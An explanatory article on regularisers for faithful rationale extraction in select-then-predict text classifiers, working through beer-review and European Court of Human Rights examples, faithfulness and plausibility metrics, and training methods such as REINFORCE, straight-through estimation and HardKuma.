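# Regularisers for faithful rationale extraction: sparsity, continuity, comprehensiveness and singularity

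## What a rationale extractor is and what the four constraints ask of it

A rationale extractor is a text classifier with two parts, a selector and a predictor. The selector reads a text and picks out some of it, called the rationale. The predictor reads only the rationale and makes the decision, so a user can read the rationale to see what the decision was based on.

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) introduced the design in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. They gave medicine as an example of where it matters, since a prediction there can drive the choice of treatment and somebody ought to be able to check its basis, but they tried it on beer reviews. Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021), in *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*, carried it over to the European Court of Human Rights, which rules on complaints that a state has breached the European Convention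 on Human Rights. Their model reads the facts of a case, paragraph by paragraph, and predicts which articles of the Convention the applicant says the state violated. The design is still in use: Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, count it and its variants among the mainstream ways of making language models interpretable. (Names vary. Much of the literature calls the selector a "generator", and the 2016 paper calls the predictor an "encoder".)

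A model split in two can still make a selection that is long or hard to read, or that contains no evidence. Builders therefore add regularisers, which are penalties in the training loss, each with its own weight. The four covered here are sparsity, continuity, comprehensiveness and singularity.

### One beer review, step by step

On the website BeerAdvocate, users describe a beer in a few sentences and give it up to five stars for appearance, smell, palate and other qualities. One reviewer in the 2016 paper had expected something different but found the beer delicious, praised "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", noted the limited carbonation and described an aroma of caramel. The reviewer gave five stars for appearance and four for smell. In this example, the appearance rating is the value to predict.

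The selector reads the entire review and computes a probability of selecting each word. From these probabilities it draws a mask, a list with a 1 for each selected word and a 0 for every other word. Suppose it selects only the six words about the colour. The predictor then receives only those six words and outputs a number between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for five stars. If it outputs 0.9 and the reviewer's actual rating is 1.0, the squared error is 0.01. The training procedure adds the penalties on the mask to this error and adjusts both networks to reduce the total.

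Training a neural network normally means changing its numbers slightly in whatever direction lowers the loss, but a mask entry cannot change slightly because it is either one or zero. Lei and colleagues instead use REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning. They draw several masks for the same review, compute the loss for each, and shift the selector's probabilities towards the masks with lower loss. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020) criticise the method for giving noisy results and depending heavily on its settings.

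The star rating is the only label, so nothing in the training data marks which words are the right ones. If the words about colour bring the predictor closer to five stars than the words about caramel do, masks that pick the colour words have a lower loss, and training moves the selector towards them. Lei and colleagues found that when the model used only a small share of the words, its error was close to that of the same kind of network reading full reviews.

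### Faithful and plausible

The more common way to explain a text classifier is to train an ordinary one and highlight words afterwards, for instance by their attention weights, which the network uses to combine the positions in a text. Jain and colleagues explain that such a heat map misleads because, in a modern network, the internal vector at the twelfth word, for example, also contains information from all the other words. A high weight there means that something in that vector mattered, but not necessarily the twelfth word. The classifier also had access to the whole text throughout.

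In the two-part design, a word with a zero in the mask never reaches the predictor, so it contributes nothing to the prediction. Liu and colleagues call this property "certification of exclusion". Because of it, *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the supporting text, treats such models as faithful by construction and does not measure their faithfulness.

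In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, a second network trained on human-written explanations will produce text that sounds right, but that text need not reflect how the classifier reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the harm with a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation leaves the judge worse off than one that looks odd.

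Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Human ratings therefore measure plausibility, and a user's success with the tool does too, though less obviously. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

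The same authors warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim somebody has to verify, and that attention was once considered inherently interpretable too. The claim is narrow for the two-part design. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) write in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* that the literature accepts a highlight as faithful if the highlighted text was provably the predictor's only input. This criterion leaves out the selector, which has read the whole text, and their doubts about the design start there.

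### The experiment on beer reviews

For their main test, Lei and colleagues used 994 beer reviews in which every sentence is labelled with the aspect it describes. They trained a separate model for each of three aspects and measured the share of selected words that fell in sentences about that aspect. Beers that score well on one aspect tend to score well on the others (the average correlation between two aspects' ratings is 63.5 per cent), so a model could have predicted a beer's look from remarks about its taste. To reduce this problem, they trained only on reviews whose ratings diverged, about 80,000 to 90,000 per aspect.

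| Precision of selected words (%) | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine on single words and word pairs | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Attention, highest-weighted words | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Selector, each word picked independently | 94.8 | 93.8 | 79.3 |
| Selector, each pick depending on earlier ones | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

All four methods selected about the same amount of text, 13 or 14 per cent for appearance and 7 per cent for the other two aspects, so the lead over attention does not come from selecting fewer words. A model supervised only by star ratings learned to select sentences on the right topic, which was a notable result in 2016.

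The result is also weaker than the percentages suggest. The labels mark what a sentence is about, not whether it justifies the rating, so even "the" counts as a hit if it appears in a sentence about appearance. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019), which used the same data, adds that reviewers often cover an aspect in a single sentence with a clear verdict. A selector can find that sentence by its topic words, so the paper calls the task relatively easy and goes on to harder ones. The test also doesn't measure whether the selected words explain the decision. Liu and colleagues give an admittedly cherry-picked example in which a model of this design correctly predicts a positive rating for appearance with a single full stop as its whole rationale.

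Precision also doesn't measure omissions. Liu and colleagues retrained the design to sort beer reviews into positive and negative, and compared its selections with human-marked rationales. On appearance, it selected about a tenth of the text with a precision of 69.3 per cent, but its recall, the share of the human-marked words that it found, was 37.6 per cent. When it selected a fifth of the text, recall rose to 74.6 per cent and precision hardly changed, so a table of precision alone would hide the improvement. The task and the networks differ from those of 2016, so these numbers do not correct the older ones.

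### The four constraints and the combined objective

A rationale has to be sufficient, meaning that the decision made from it should match the decision made from the full text. The predictor receives only the rationale, so the ordinary classification loss already penalises an insufficient one and no separate penalty is needed. The four constraints cover requirements that this loss does not enforce.

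- Sparsity holds the rationale to a small or preset size, because otherwise the selector could pass on the entire text, which is always sufficient and explains nothing.
- Continuity puts a price on every switch between selected and unselected text, so that the rationale does not fall apart into scattered words.
- Comprehensiveness requires the complement, which is everything the mask leaves out, to predict the label worse than the rationale does, so that useful evidence does not stay outside.
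- Singularity requires the mask to predict better than a random mask of the target size, because a mask can beat its own complement and still be a poor choice.

The first two come from Lei and colleagues, the third from *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* and the fourth from Chalkidis and colleagues.

The third constraint, comprehensiveness, also guards against degeneration, in which the selection signals the label by a code and shows no evidence. Suppose the selector picks the first word of the text whenever the label is negative and the last word whenever it is positive. The predictor can learn to check which end the word came from and will be right every time, even if the word is "the". Sparsity and continuity don't exclude this, because a one-word rationale is both short and unbroken. But all the real evidence is still in the complement, so a second predictor that reads the complement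 will do well too, and the comprehensiveness penalty applies.

If a case has three relevant paragraphs and the mask selects two of them, the complement contains only one. The mask therefore scores better than its complement easily, even though a better mask exists. To push the selector towards better masks, Chalkidis and colleagues added singularity, which compares the mask with a random one, drawn anew for each case in each pass through the data.

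The whole objective is then a sum:

$$L = L_{\text{classification}} + \lambda_s L_{\text{sparsity}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{continuity}} + \lambda_g L_{\text{comprehensiveness}} + \lambda_r L_{\text{singularity}}$$

Each $\lambda$ is a weight that the builder chooses, and a weight of zero switches its penalty off. With $\lambda_g = \lambda_r = 0$ the formula reduces to the design of 2016. (The version for court cases also contains terms that train the model to predict from the complement and from the random mask, since a comparison with an untrained opponent would be too easy to win.)

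The regulariser weights affect which mask training favours. Suppose one mask has a classification loss of 0.30 but overshoots the target size by 20 percentage points, for a sparsity penalty of 0.20, while another has a classification loss of 0.31 and meets the target exactly. With $\lambda_s = 0.1$, the totals are 0.32 and 0.31, so training favours the shorter rationale. Lowering $\lambda_s$ to 0.01 reduces the first total to 0.302, and training then favours the longer one.

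### The scores

The penalties act during training. Evaluating the resulting rationales requires metrics computed on the trained model, with one group for faithfulness and another for plausibility.

DeYoung and colleagues introduced the two scores usually used to measure faithfulness, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Both measure how much the probability of the model's predicted class drops when the model no longer receives the full text. The sufficiency score is the drop when the model receives only the rationale, so lower is better. The comprehensiveness score is the drop when the model receives the text without the rationale, so higher is better. Say a model gives "violation" a probability of 0.90 from the full text, 0.85 from the rationale alone and 0.60 from the rest. Its sufficiency score is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 and its comprehensiveness score is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. Either score can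 be negative. A negative comprehensiveness score means that the model became more confident in its prediction without the rationale. Chalkidis and colleagues use the same subtraction but take the probabilities of the correct labels, whichever labels the model predicted.

"Comprehensiveness" refers to both a loss and a score, and Chalkidis and colleagues warn against confusing them. The comprehensiveness loss is a term in the training objective, so it changes the model. It compares the rationale with the complement, and training pushes it down. The comprehensiveness score compares the full text with the complement and is ideally high. It measures the model without changing it, so even a model trained without the loss has a score.

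Other scores compare the rationale with one that people have marked. The court cases have two kinds of reference. Silver rationales are the paragraphs that the court cites in its reasoning, which a program can find. Gold rationales are the paragraphs that a legal expert marked by hand in 50 of the test cases.

Suppose the expert marked four paragraphs and the model selected five, two of which are among the expert's four. Precision is 2/5 = 0.4 and recall is 2/4 = 0.5. Rationale F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. F1 depends on the number of paragraphs selected, so two models that select different amounts are hard to compare. Mean R-precision (mRP) avoids this by ranking the model's selected paragraphs by its confidence in them and scoring only the top *k*, where *k* is the number of paragraphs the expert marked. If two of the model's top four are among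 the expert's four, the case scores 0.5. If the expert marked two paragraphs in a second case and the model ranks both at the top, that case scores 1.0, and the mean over the two cases is 0.75.

A high F1 or mRP means that the model picked the text an expert would pick. DeYoung and colleagues point out that the model may not have relied on that text.

### High scores and an unconvinced lawyer

Recent work on the same court shows how much the two families can differ. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, trained a classifier to predict whether the court found a violation, then applied two methods that extract rationales from a finished model. MaRC optimises a mask for each text to make the rationale sufficient, comprehensive and compact, conditions much like those above. ISR tries several ways of scoring words and keeps, for each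 text, the one whose selection shifts the prediction most when masked.

Their scores are variants of DeYoung's. They reverse sufficiency so that higher is better, and scale both scores by the model's output on a blank text. (If a blank text gave "violation" a probability of 0.50 in the example above, the scaled scores would be 0.875 for sufficiency and 0.75 for comprehensiveness.) MaRC scored 0.61 for sufficiency and 0.78 for comprehensiveness, against 0.25 and 0.45 for randomly chosen text. ISR scored 0.28 and 0.62, so its sufficiency was barely better than that of randomly chosen text.

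A legal expert then read only the extracted rationales for ten cases and judged whether each rationale supported the finding of a violation and whether it was enough to conclude that there was one. The expert answered no to both questions in seven of the ten cases for MaRC and in nine for ISR. This is a small test with only one expert, and neither method is a select-then-predict model, so the result is not direct evidence against the design of Lei and colleagues. But MaRC did well on both faithfulness scores and its rationales still usually failed to convince the expert, as one would expect if the scores measure something other than plausibility.

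Many of the expert's objections concerned the form of the selections. Many selections were useless fragments, such as a noun without a verb, an irrelevant date, or "stated that, based". A second expert had marked the same ten cases by hand, knowing only the article at issue and that the court had found a violation. This expert marked 91 passages to MaRC's 168, with fewer words in total (3,959 tokens against 5,183). The first expert found the hand-marked passages far more sufficient. Most were whole paragraphs or long unbroken parts of them.

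## Choosing words or paragraphs, and hiding the rest of the text

Each entry in a mask stands for one unit of text, and the designer has to choose that unit before applying any penalty. Lei and colleagues used single words. *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) used sentences, and Chalkidis and colleagues used the numbered paragraphs of a court judgment.

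A text of $n$ units has $2^n$ possible masks, since each unit is either in or out. The average beer review has about 145 words and therefore about $4 \times 10^{43}$ masks. A court case with 25 paragraphs has about 34 million, which is still too many to try for each of thousands of training cases. The longest case has 259 paragraphs, and so many more masks than the beer review. Limiting the size of the selection cuts the number sharply. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) simplifies its analysis by having the selector pick exactly one sentence, so a text of 25 sentences has only 25 masks.

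Single words are also hard to read out of context. The legal expert who read Namazov and colleagues' selections found many useless because they were fragments. A whole paragraph avoids this problem but can still depend on its neighbours. One in the court dataset reads "The poem was later published in another newspaper", and a reader needs the previous paragraph to know which poem. Paragraphs are also less precise, since the mask cannot pick out the decisive phrase inside a long one. Chalkidis and colleagues accept this because each numbered paragraph states its facts concisely, at a level of detail that suits legal reasoning.

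The unit also has to be small compared with the text. Paranjape and colleagues left out two of the ERASER benchmark's datasets partly because their inputs are only one or two sentences long. On movie reviews, their word-level model classified better than their sentence-level model, scoring 93.5 against 84.0. But it used a different network, so the choice of unit may not explain any of the gain.

Neighbouring words often form a phrase, so it makes sense to select them together. But the court sets out the facts of a judgment chronologically, so neighbouring paragraphs may concern different complaints. In *Brajović and Others v. Montenegro*, the evidence that the proceedings took too long is in paragraph 8, on the first trial, and paragraphs 20 to 22, on the later ones. The model of Chalkidis and colleagues selected paragraphs 10, 13, 18 and 21, apparently because they mention higher courts.

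### The court dataset

The dataset has 11,000 cases, with 9,000 for training, 1,000 for development and 1,000 for testing. Each case has about 25 paragraphs of facts on average. The model makes 40 yes-or-no predictions per case, one for each article of the Convention that a state can violate. Applicants allege violations of 1.7 or 1.8 articles per case on average. All 40 predictions use the same mask, so the mask does not show which paragraph supports which article. When discussing one odd selection, Chalkidis and colleagues could only guess that the model had picked the paragraph to justify an allegation about property.

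The 1,000 test cases are the most recent, with rulings from October 2017 to July 2019. They are spread unevenly across articles and countries, with 394 involving Article 6, the right to a fair trial, and 229 against Russia.

The silver rationales come from the court's cross-references. When the judges rule on an allegation, they often refer back to the facts with a phrase such as "See paragraphs 2 and 4." Chalkidis and colleagues found these phrases in the decisions with regular expressions (patterns that match text) and retrieved the paragraphs they cite. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for the ECtHR cases dataset*, silver rationales make up 24 per cent of the paragraphs in the training set, 30 per cent in the development set and 31 per cent in the test set. Individual cases can be far from these averages; the card's sample record, for example, has 34 numbered paragraphs and four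 labels, but only one silver paragraph.

This method costs almost nothing and gives a reference for every part of the dataset. But judges may cite a paragraph while rejecting an allegation, and the search misses any fact they restate without giving its number. A silver label is therefore weaker evidence than a person's judgement that the paragraph supports the allegation.

Dimitris Tsarapatsanis, a law lecturer at York and a co-author of the paper, annotated the gold rationales for 50 test cases. The team chose cases with 15 to 35 paragraphs, spread across defendant states as far as possible, with allegations under articles 2 (life), 3 (torture), 5 (liberty) and 6 (fair trial). Interpreting these articles depends more on the facts than interpreting others does. In each case he first decided from the facts which of the four articles the applicant should have invoked, then marked the paragraphs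 that clearly indicated those allegations.

His first step also measured how hard the prediction task is for a lawyer. He reached a micro-F1 of 92.3 per cent against the articles that applicants had invoked, and the best model reached 87.6 (micro-F1 pools the decisions on all articles before computing F1). Some of his errors were extra allegations under Articles 3 and 5, and he explained that lawyers often advise applicants to raise only what they can prove. An applicant without documents may leave out a claim of torture even though the facts suggest it, so the labels depend partly on legal tactics that do not appear in the text.

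The 50 cases are a favourable sample. Against silver rationales, models mostly score 2 to 4 points lower on the full test set than on these cases. Chalkidis and colleagues expected this because they picked the more explainable articles. With only one person's marks, we also can't measure how far two lawyers would agree. Namazov and colleagues list gold-standard errors in previously published datasets from the same court, which is a good reason to check some records by hand before training on any of them.

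### From paragraphs to a prediction

The court model first runs BERT, a pretrained language network, on each paragraph separately, producing one vector per paragraph with no information from the others. Two further Transformer layers then use attention to mix information between these vectors, so each output vector reflects its paragraph in the context of the whole case.

The model passes these contextual vectors through two small trained layers, called projections. It uses the output of the first to compute a selection probability for each paragraph, and the mask is 1 wherever that probability exceeds 0.5. The second produces a classification vector for each paragraph. The model masks out the classification vectors of unselected paragraphs and combines the rest by max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each position. For example, two selected paragraphs with vectors (0.2, 0.9) and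 (0.7, 0.1) would give (0.7, 0.9). The model predicts the 40 articles from this pooled vector.

Earlier designs gave the selector and the predictor separate encoders. Chalkidis and colleagues used the development cases to compare their own version with a two-encoder version and with one that omits the two projections.

| Version | Parameters (millions) | Articles, micro-F1 | Silver mRP | Silver F1 |
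|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two encoders | 82.8 | 73.4 ± 0.6 | 35.1 ± 7.9 | 29.3 ± 8.7 |
| One encoder, no projections | 41.4 | 73.5 ± 0.7 | 29.2 ± 7.9 | 26.4 ± 7.9 |
| One encoder, two projections | 41.9 | 73.2 ± 0.5 | 35.9 ± 4.7 | 39.0 ± 4.9 |

All three predict the articles about equally well. With half the parameters, the shared encoder with projections matches the two-encoder version on one rationale score and leads it by almost ten points on the other. The spreads are wide, so I would be a stretch to call it clearly better, but it is at least as good and much smaller. (The paper gives 35.9 as mRP here and as F1 in another comparison of the same model, so one of the two tables probably has its column labels swapped. The conclusion holds either way.)

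Sharing can also go badly wrong. When Jiang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *You Only Forward Once*, used one BERT for both the selector and the predictor, F1 against human-marked words fell from 82.8 to 25.6 on the appearance of beers. Accuracy dropped only from 86.4 to 84.2 per cent, so a builder who watched accuracy alone would have missed the failure. Sharing had helped in earlier work with small recurrent networks. The shared BERT runs twice, once on the full text and once on the selected words, while the court model encodes the case once and masks afterwards.

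### Training a yes-or-no selection

Because gradient descent cannot pass through a mask of ones and zeros, Lei and colleagues use REINFORCE. Let $p_\theta(z)$ be the probability that a selector with parameters $\theta$ draws the mask $z$, and $c(z)$ the total loss with that mask, penalties included. Training should lower the expected loss, whose gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_z p_\theta(z)\,c(z) = \sum_z c(z)\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(z) = \sum_z p_\theta(z)\,c(z)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z).$$

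The last step uses the identity $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$. The right-hand side is an average over masks drawn from the selector, so a few draws $z_1, \dots, z_K$ are enough to estimate it:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} c(z_k)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z_k).$$

The loss is used only as a number, so training does not require differentiating through the choice of mask. The predictor's parameters do not need this method, because the loss has an ordinary gradient with respect to them for any given mask.

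A small example shows why the estimate is noisy. Suppose only one paragraph is in doubt, and the selector computes its selection probability, 0.6, by applying a sigmoid (a function that turns any number into a probability) to a score $s$. The loss is 0.2 with the paragraph and 0.5 without it, so training should raise $s$. The derivative of $\log p$ with respect to $s$ is 0.4 when the draw includes the paragraph and −0.6 when it does not.

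A draw that includes the paragraph therefore gives an estimate of 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so this draw lowers $s$, which is the wrong direction. A draw without the paragraph gives 0.5 × (−0.6) = −0.30 and raises $s$. The probability-weighted average is −0.072, which is correct, but more than half of draws move $s$ in the wrong direction. A standard remedy is to subtract a constant from the loss. Subtracting 0.35 changes the two estimates to −0.06 and −0.09 and leaves the average at −0.072. The problem is worse in a review of 145 words, because one loss multiplies the terms for all the words at once and gives little information about any one of them. Paranjape and colleagues found the method unstable, with highly variable results, and dropped it.

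The court model uses the straight-through estimator. In the forward pass, a paragraph with a probability of 0.6 clears the threshold, so its mask entry is set to 1. The threshold function has a slope of zero everywhere except at the jump, so the selector could not learn from the true gradient. The backward pass therefore ignores the threshold and passes the mask entry's gradient unchanged to the probability.

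This takes one pass per case and no random draws, but the gradient is biased. It measures how the loss would change if the paragraph's vector were scaled slightly, and removing the paragraph altogether may have a quite different effect. The fixed threshold also reduces exploration. A paragraph with probability 0.4 stays out until its probability rises above the threshold, whereas random sampling would include it in about four draws out of ten.

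Paranjape and colleagues chose the Gumbel-softmax, which keeps the randomness but replaces the hard mask with a smooth one during training. For a yes-or-no choice with probability $p$, its usual form is

$$m^* = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log p - \log(1-p) + g_1 - g_2}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, $g_1$ and $g_2$ are random numbers from the Gumbel distribution, and $\tau$ is a temperature. The value $m^*$ lies between 0 and 1, exceeds 0.5 with probability $p$, and comes closer to a hard choice as $\tau$ falls. Because the randomness sits in $g_1$ and $g_2$, the gradient can flow through $p$. (Paranjape and colleagues print a shorter formula, with $\log p$ and one noise term. Taken literally, it would put $m^*$ above 0.5 only 59 per cent of the time when $p$ is 0.9.)

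A soft mask lets some hidden text through during training, since a sentence with $m^* = 0.1$ still contributes a little. At test time, Paranjape and colleagues switch to a hard selection, keeping the fixed share of sentences with the highest probabilities. HardKuma, another method with differentiable masks, has also done better than REINFORCE-style training, according to *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022).

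### How hidden paragraphs reach the prediction

None of these training methods decides where in the network the mask applies, and the court model applies it late. By then the two Transformer layers have already mixed the paragraphs. If $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the paragraphs, the contextual vector of paragraph $i$ is

$$u_i = f_i(x_1, \dots, x_n).$$

Masking paragraph $j$ removes $u_j$, but $x_j$ is still an input to every other vector, including those that the mask keeps.

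In the case about the poem, if the mask selected only the sentence about the second newspaper, the vector for that sentence could also carry information from a paragraph the mask hides, which says that a city court had ordered the plaintiff to pay the applicant. A user would see one harmless sentence and could not tell that the prediction drew on the court order. Jain and colleagues made the same objection to attention heat maps over words, and here it applies to paragraphs.

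Chalkidis and colleagues concede this leak. The court model therefore lacks certification of exclusion, the guarantee that hidden text contributes nothing to the prediction. High rationale scores cannot make up for the missing guarantee.

Information also leaks from the rationale to the complement. If the vectors of unselected paragraphs contain evidence from a selected one, the model may predict well from the complement even when the selection is right, so comparing the complement with the rationale becomes less informative. The faithfulness scores have the same weakness if an evaluator hides paragraphs this late in the network.

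The mathematics shows only that information can leak, so how much leaks has to be measured. A builder could keep the mask fixed, rewrite a hidden paragraph and check whether the predicted articles change. If they do, the hidden text is affecting the decision.

### Hiding the text itself

A strict design masks the text before encoding it, so the predictor computes its vectors from the selected units alone. Paranjape and colleagues do this with two separate BERT models. They apply the sentence mask at every attention head in every layer of the predictor, so hidden sentences cannot affect later layers. With the mask fixed, rewriting a hidden sentence could not change the prediction. If a dataset includes a question about the text, the question stays visible.

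The obvious drawback is speed. Jiang and colleagues point out that the text goes through an encoder twice, and that the second pass can't start until the first finishes. With a large pretrained network, the delay is considerable.

Strict models also tend to be less accurate than models that use the full text. Paranjape and colleagues compared three versions on five tasks: checking claims (FEVER), reading comprehension (MultiRC and BoolQ), movie reviews, and reports of medical trials (Evidence Inference).

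| Weighted F1 | Full text | Sentences the model selects | Sentences people marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 89.5 | 84.7 | 91.8 |
| MultiRC | 66.8 | 62.1 | 76.6 |
| Movies | 91.0 | 84.0 | 97.0 |
| BoolQ | 65.6 | 65.2 | 85.9 |
| Evidence Inference | 52.1 | 46.3 | 71.7 |

The strict model scores between 0.4 and 7 points lower than a model that reads the full text. But a model trained and tested on only the human-marked sentences beats the full-text model on all five tasks, so hiding text need not hurt performance if the selection is good. Some of that advantage may be spurious. *What to Learn, and How* (2021) warns of label leakage, in which a model learns from how people mark rationales as well as from what the marked words mean.

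The same paper describes a problem with using a classifier trained on full texts as the predictor. Text with most of its words missing is unlike the classifier's training data, so its predictions may fail for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Deleting the hidden words did less harm than replacing each one with BERT's mask symbol. A predictor trained on rationales from the start avoids most of this mismatch, whether it is trained jointly with the selector or after it, as in some of the models DeYoung and colleagues tested.

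Jiang and colleagues instead gave up the guarantee that the prediction comes from the rationale alone, and ask only that the rationale support the prediction. Their model runs BERT once, keeps every word in the early layers, then drops words in the middle layers until only the rationale remains. By that stage the remaining vectors already contain information from the full text. On appearance, the F1 against human-marked words rose to 89.2, from 82.8 for their strict model with BERT.

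They also trained a new BERT on the extracted rationales alone. It reached 86.8 per cent accuracy, against 90.1 for one trained on full texts and 75.9 for always guessing the more common label. The rationales contain much of the evidence, but this does not show that the original model relied on them.

The court model could probably have had the guarantee with little extra computation. BERT processes each paragraph separately, so its original vectors contain no information from other paragraphs. The selector could still use the contextual vectors, while the model applied the mask to the original BERT vectors and ran two Transformer layers again on the selected ones. BERT, which requires the most computation, would still run only once. The predictor would lose the context from hidden paragraphs, so in a case like *Brajović* it could connect the first trial to the later ones only if the selector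 picked the paragraphs about both.

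## Sparsity: how much text to select

An extra paragraph rarely makes a prediction worse, so the classification loss does little to make the selector leave text out. When Chalkidis and colleagues trained the court model without a sparsity penalty, it selected 90.3 per cent of the paragraphs on average. A sparsity penalty adds a term to the loss that depends only on how much text the mask selects. It has mainly taken three forms: penalising every selected unit, penalising selection above a limit, and penalising deviation from a target in either direction.

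### A price, a limit or a target

Let $z_i$ be the mask entry for unit $i$, $N$ the number of units in the text, and $s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i z_i$ the share of units that the mask selects.

Lei and colleagues put a price on every selected word:

$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = \sum_i z_i$$

They used weights between 0.0002 and 0.0004 for the precision test on beer reviews. At 0.0003, selecting 13 per cent of an average review, or about 19 words, incurs a penalty of 0.0057. This is substantial compared with the mean squared error of 0.0087 for the same kind of network given full reviews. A further word is worth selecting only if it lowers the expected squared error by more than 0.0003.

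This penalty does not set the length of a rationale directly. Lei and colleagues tried several weights for the penalty and kept those that gave rationales "neither too long nor too short". The right weight also depends on the task. For matching similar questions on the forum Ask Ubuntu, which uses a different loss, their weights ranged from 0.008 to 0.015, at least twenty times as high as for the beer reviews.

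Jain and colleagues changed the penalty so that it applies only above a chosen share $d$:

$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = \max(0,\; s - d)$$

Chalkidis and colleagues instead penalise the distance from a target share $T$, whether the selection is too long or too short:

$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = |T - s|$$

Take a case with 20 paragraphs and set both $d$ and $T$ to 0.3, which is six paragraphs. Before weighting, the penalties are:

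| Form of the penalty | 2 paragraphs selected | 6 selected | 15 selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per paragraph | 2 | 6 | 15 |
| Excess over a 30% limit | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Distance from a 30% target | 0.20 | 0 | 0.45 |

(The price uses a count and the other two use shares, so the price needs a much smaller weight.)

The forms differ most when the rationale is short, because a target lengthens short rationales as well as shortening long ones. Suppose two paragraphs contain all the evidence. Adding a third raises the penalty if every selected paragraph is penalised, and makes no difference if only text above a limit is penalised. With a target, adding it lowers the penalty by 0.05, even if the paragraph only gives the applicant's date of birth. At a weight of 0.1, this reduces the loss by 0.005, so training favours adding the useless paragraph unless it raises the classification loss by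 more than 0.005.

None of the three penalties distinguishes a good paragraph from a bad one. In the 20-paragraph case, each mask entry changes the share by the same 1/20, so when 15 paragraphs are selected, the penalty pushes down equally on every paragraph's probability. Only the classification loss and any other penalties in use can determine which paragraphs stay.

### The weight in the court model

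Chalkidis and colleagues set the target at 30 per cent, the average share of silver paragraphs in the development cases. They then tried five weights on those cases, with five training runs for each.

| Sparsity weight | Paragraphs selected (%) | Articles, micro-F1 | Silver mRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.3 ± 19.3 | 73.3 ± 0.9 | 35.1 ± 5.5 |
| 0.01 | 30.3 ± 2.7 | 72.9 ± 0.4 | 36.8 ± 8.8 |
| 0.1 | 31.7 ± 1.1 | 73.2 ± 0.5 | 39.0 ± 4.9 |
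| 0.5 | 37.6 ± 7.5 | 71.3 ± 0.9 | 30.0 ± 8.4 |
| 1.0 | 35.7 ± 5.6 | 71.1 ± 1.7 | 38.7 ± 7.6 |

The results for a weight of zero would be consistent with four runs that selected every paragraph and one that selected about half. Raising the weight to just 0.01 cut the selection from 90 to 30 per cent, even though a cut of that size lowers the total loss by only 0.006. The model still classified almost as well, so most of the extra paragraphs evidently did little to help classification.

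The sweep shows clearly that the penalty controls length, but it is only weak evidence that the penalty improves the choice of text. The mRP rises from 35.1 to 39.0 as the weight increases from 0 to 0.1, but this difference is smaller than the spread between runs in either row. The mRP also scores only the paragraphs that the model ranks highest, so leaving out the rest does not raise it.

Weights of 0.5 and 1.0 lower classification F1 by about two points. They also overshoot the 30 per cent target, even though one would expect a stronger penalty to land closer to it. This may be because the penalty pushes all the probabilities in a case up or down together, so a large weight can swamp the differences between paragraphs and send the selection back and forth across the target. Chalkidis and colleagues chose 0.1 and kept it fixed while they tuned the other penalties.

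### Letting training set the weight

A sweep like this requires a set of training runs for each new dataset. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019) presents a method that lets the builder specify the share of text to select, then adjusts the weight automatically during training. The method depends on HardKuma, a probability distribution for mask entries that makes the expected length of the selected text easy to calculate.

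For each word, the selector computes two positive numbers, $a$ and $b$, which set the shape of a Kumaraswamy distribution on [0, 1]. The method draws a value from this distribution, stretches it to a slightly wider interval, for instance [−0.1, 1.1], and then clips it back to [0, 1]. Many mask entries are therefore exactly 0 or 1, but training can still use ordinary gradients through the draw instead of REINFORCE.

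The probability that a value of at most $k$ comes out of the original distribution is $1-(1-k^a)^b$. A stretched value falls to 0 or below when the original value is at most 0.1/1.2, or 1/12, so

$$P(z_i = 0) = 1 - \left(1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{12}\right)^{a}\right)^{b}.$$

With $a = b = 0.5$, this gives 0.157, and the word has a probability of 0.843 of getting through at least partly. Adding up these probabilities over the text gives the expected number of selected words without drawing a single mask. Dividing by $N$ gives the expected share, $R$, and training then solves

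$$\max_{\lambda}\; \min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{classification}} + \lambda\,(R - T),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of both networks. While the selection is longer than the target, $R - T$ is positive and the outer maximisation raises $\lambda$, so text becomes more expensive. Once the selection is too short, $\lambda$ falls. This technique is called Lagrangian relaxation.

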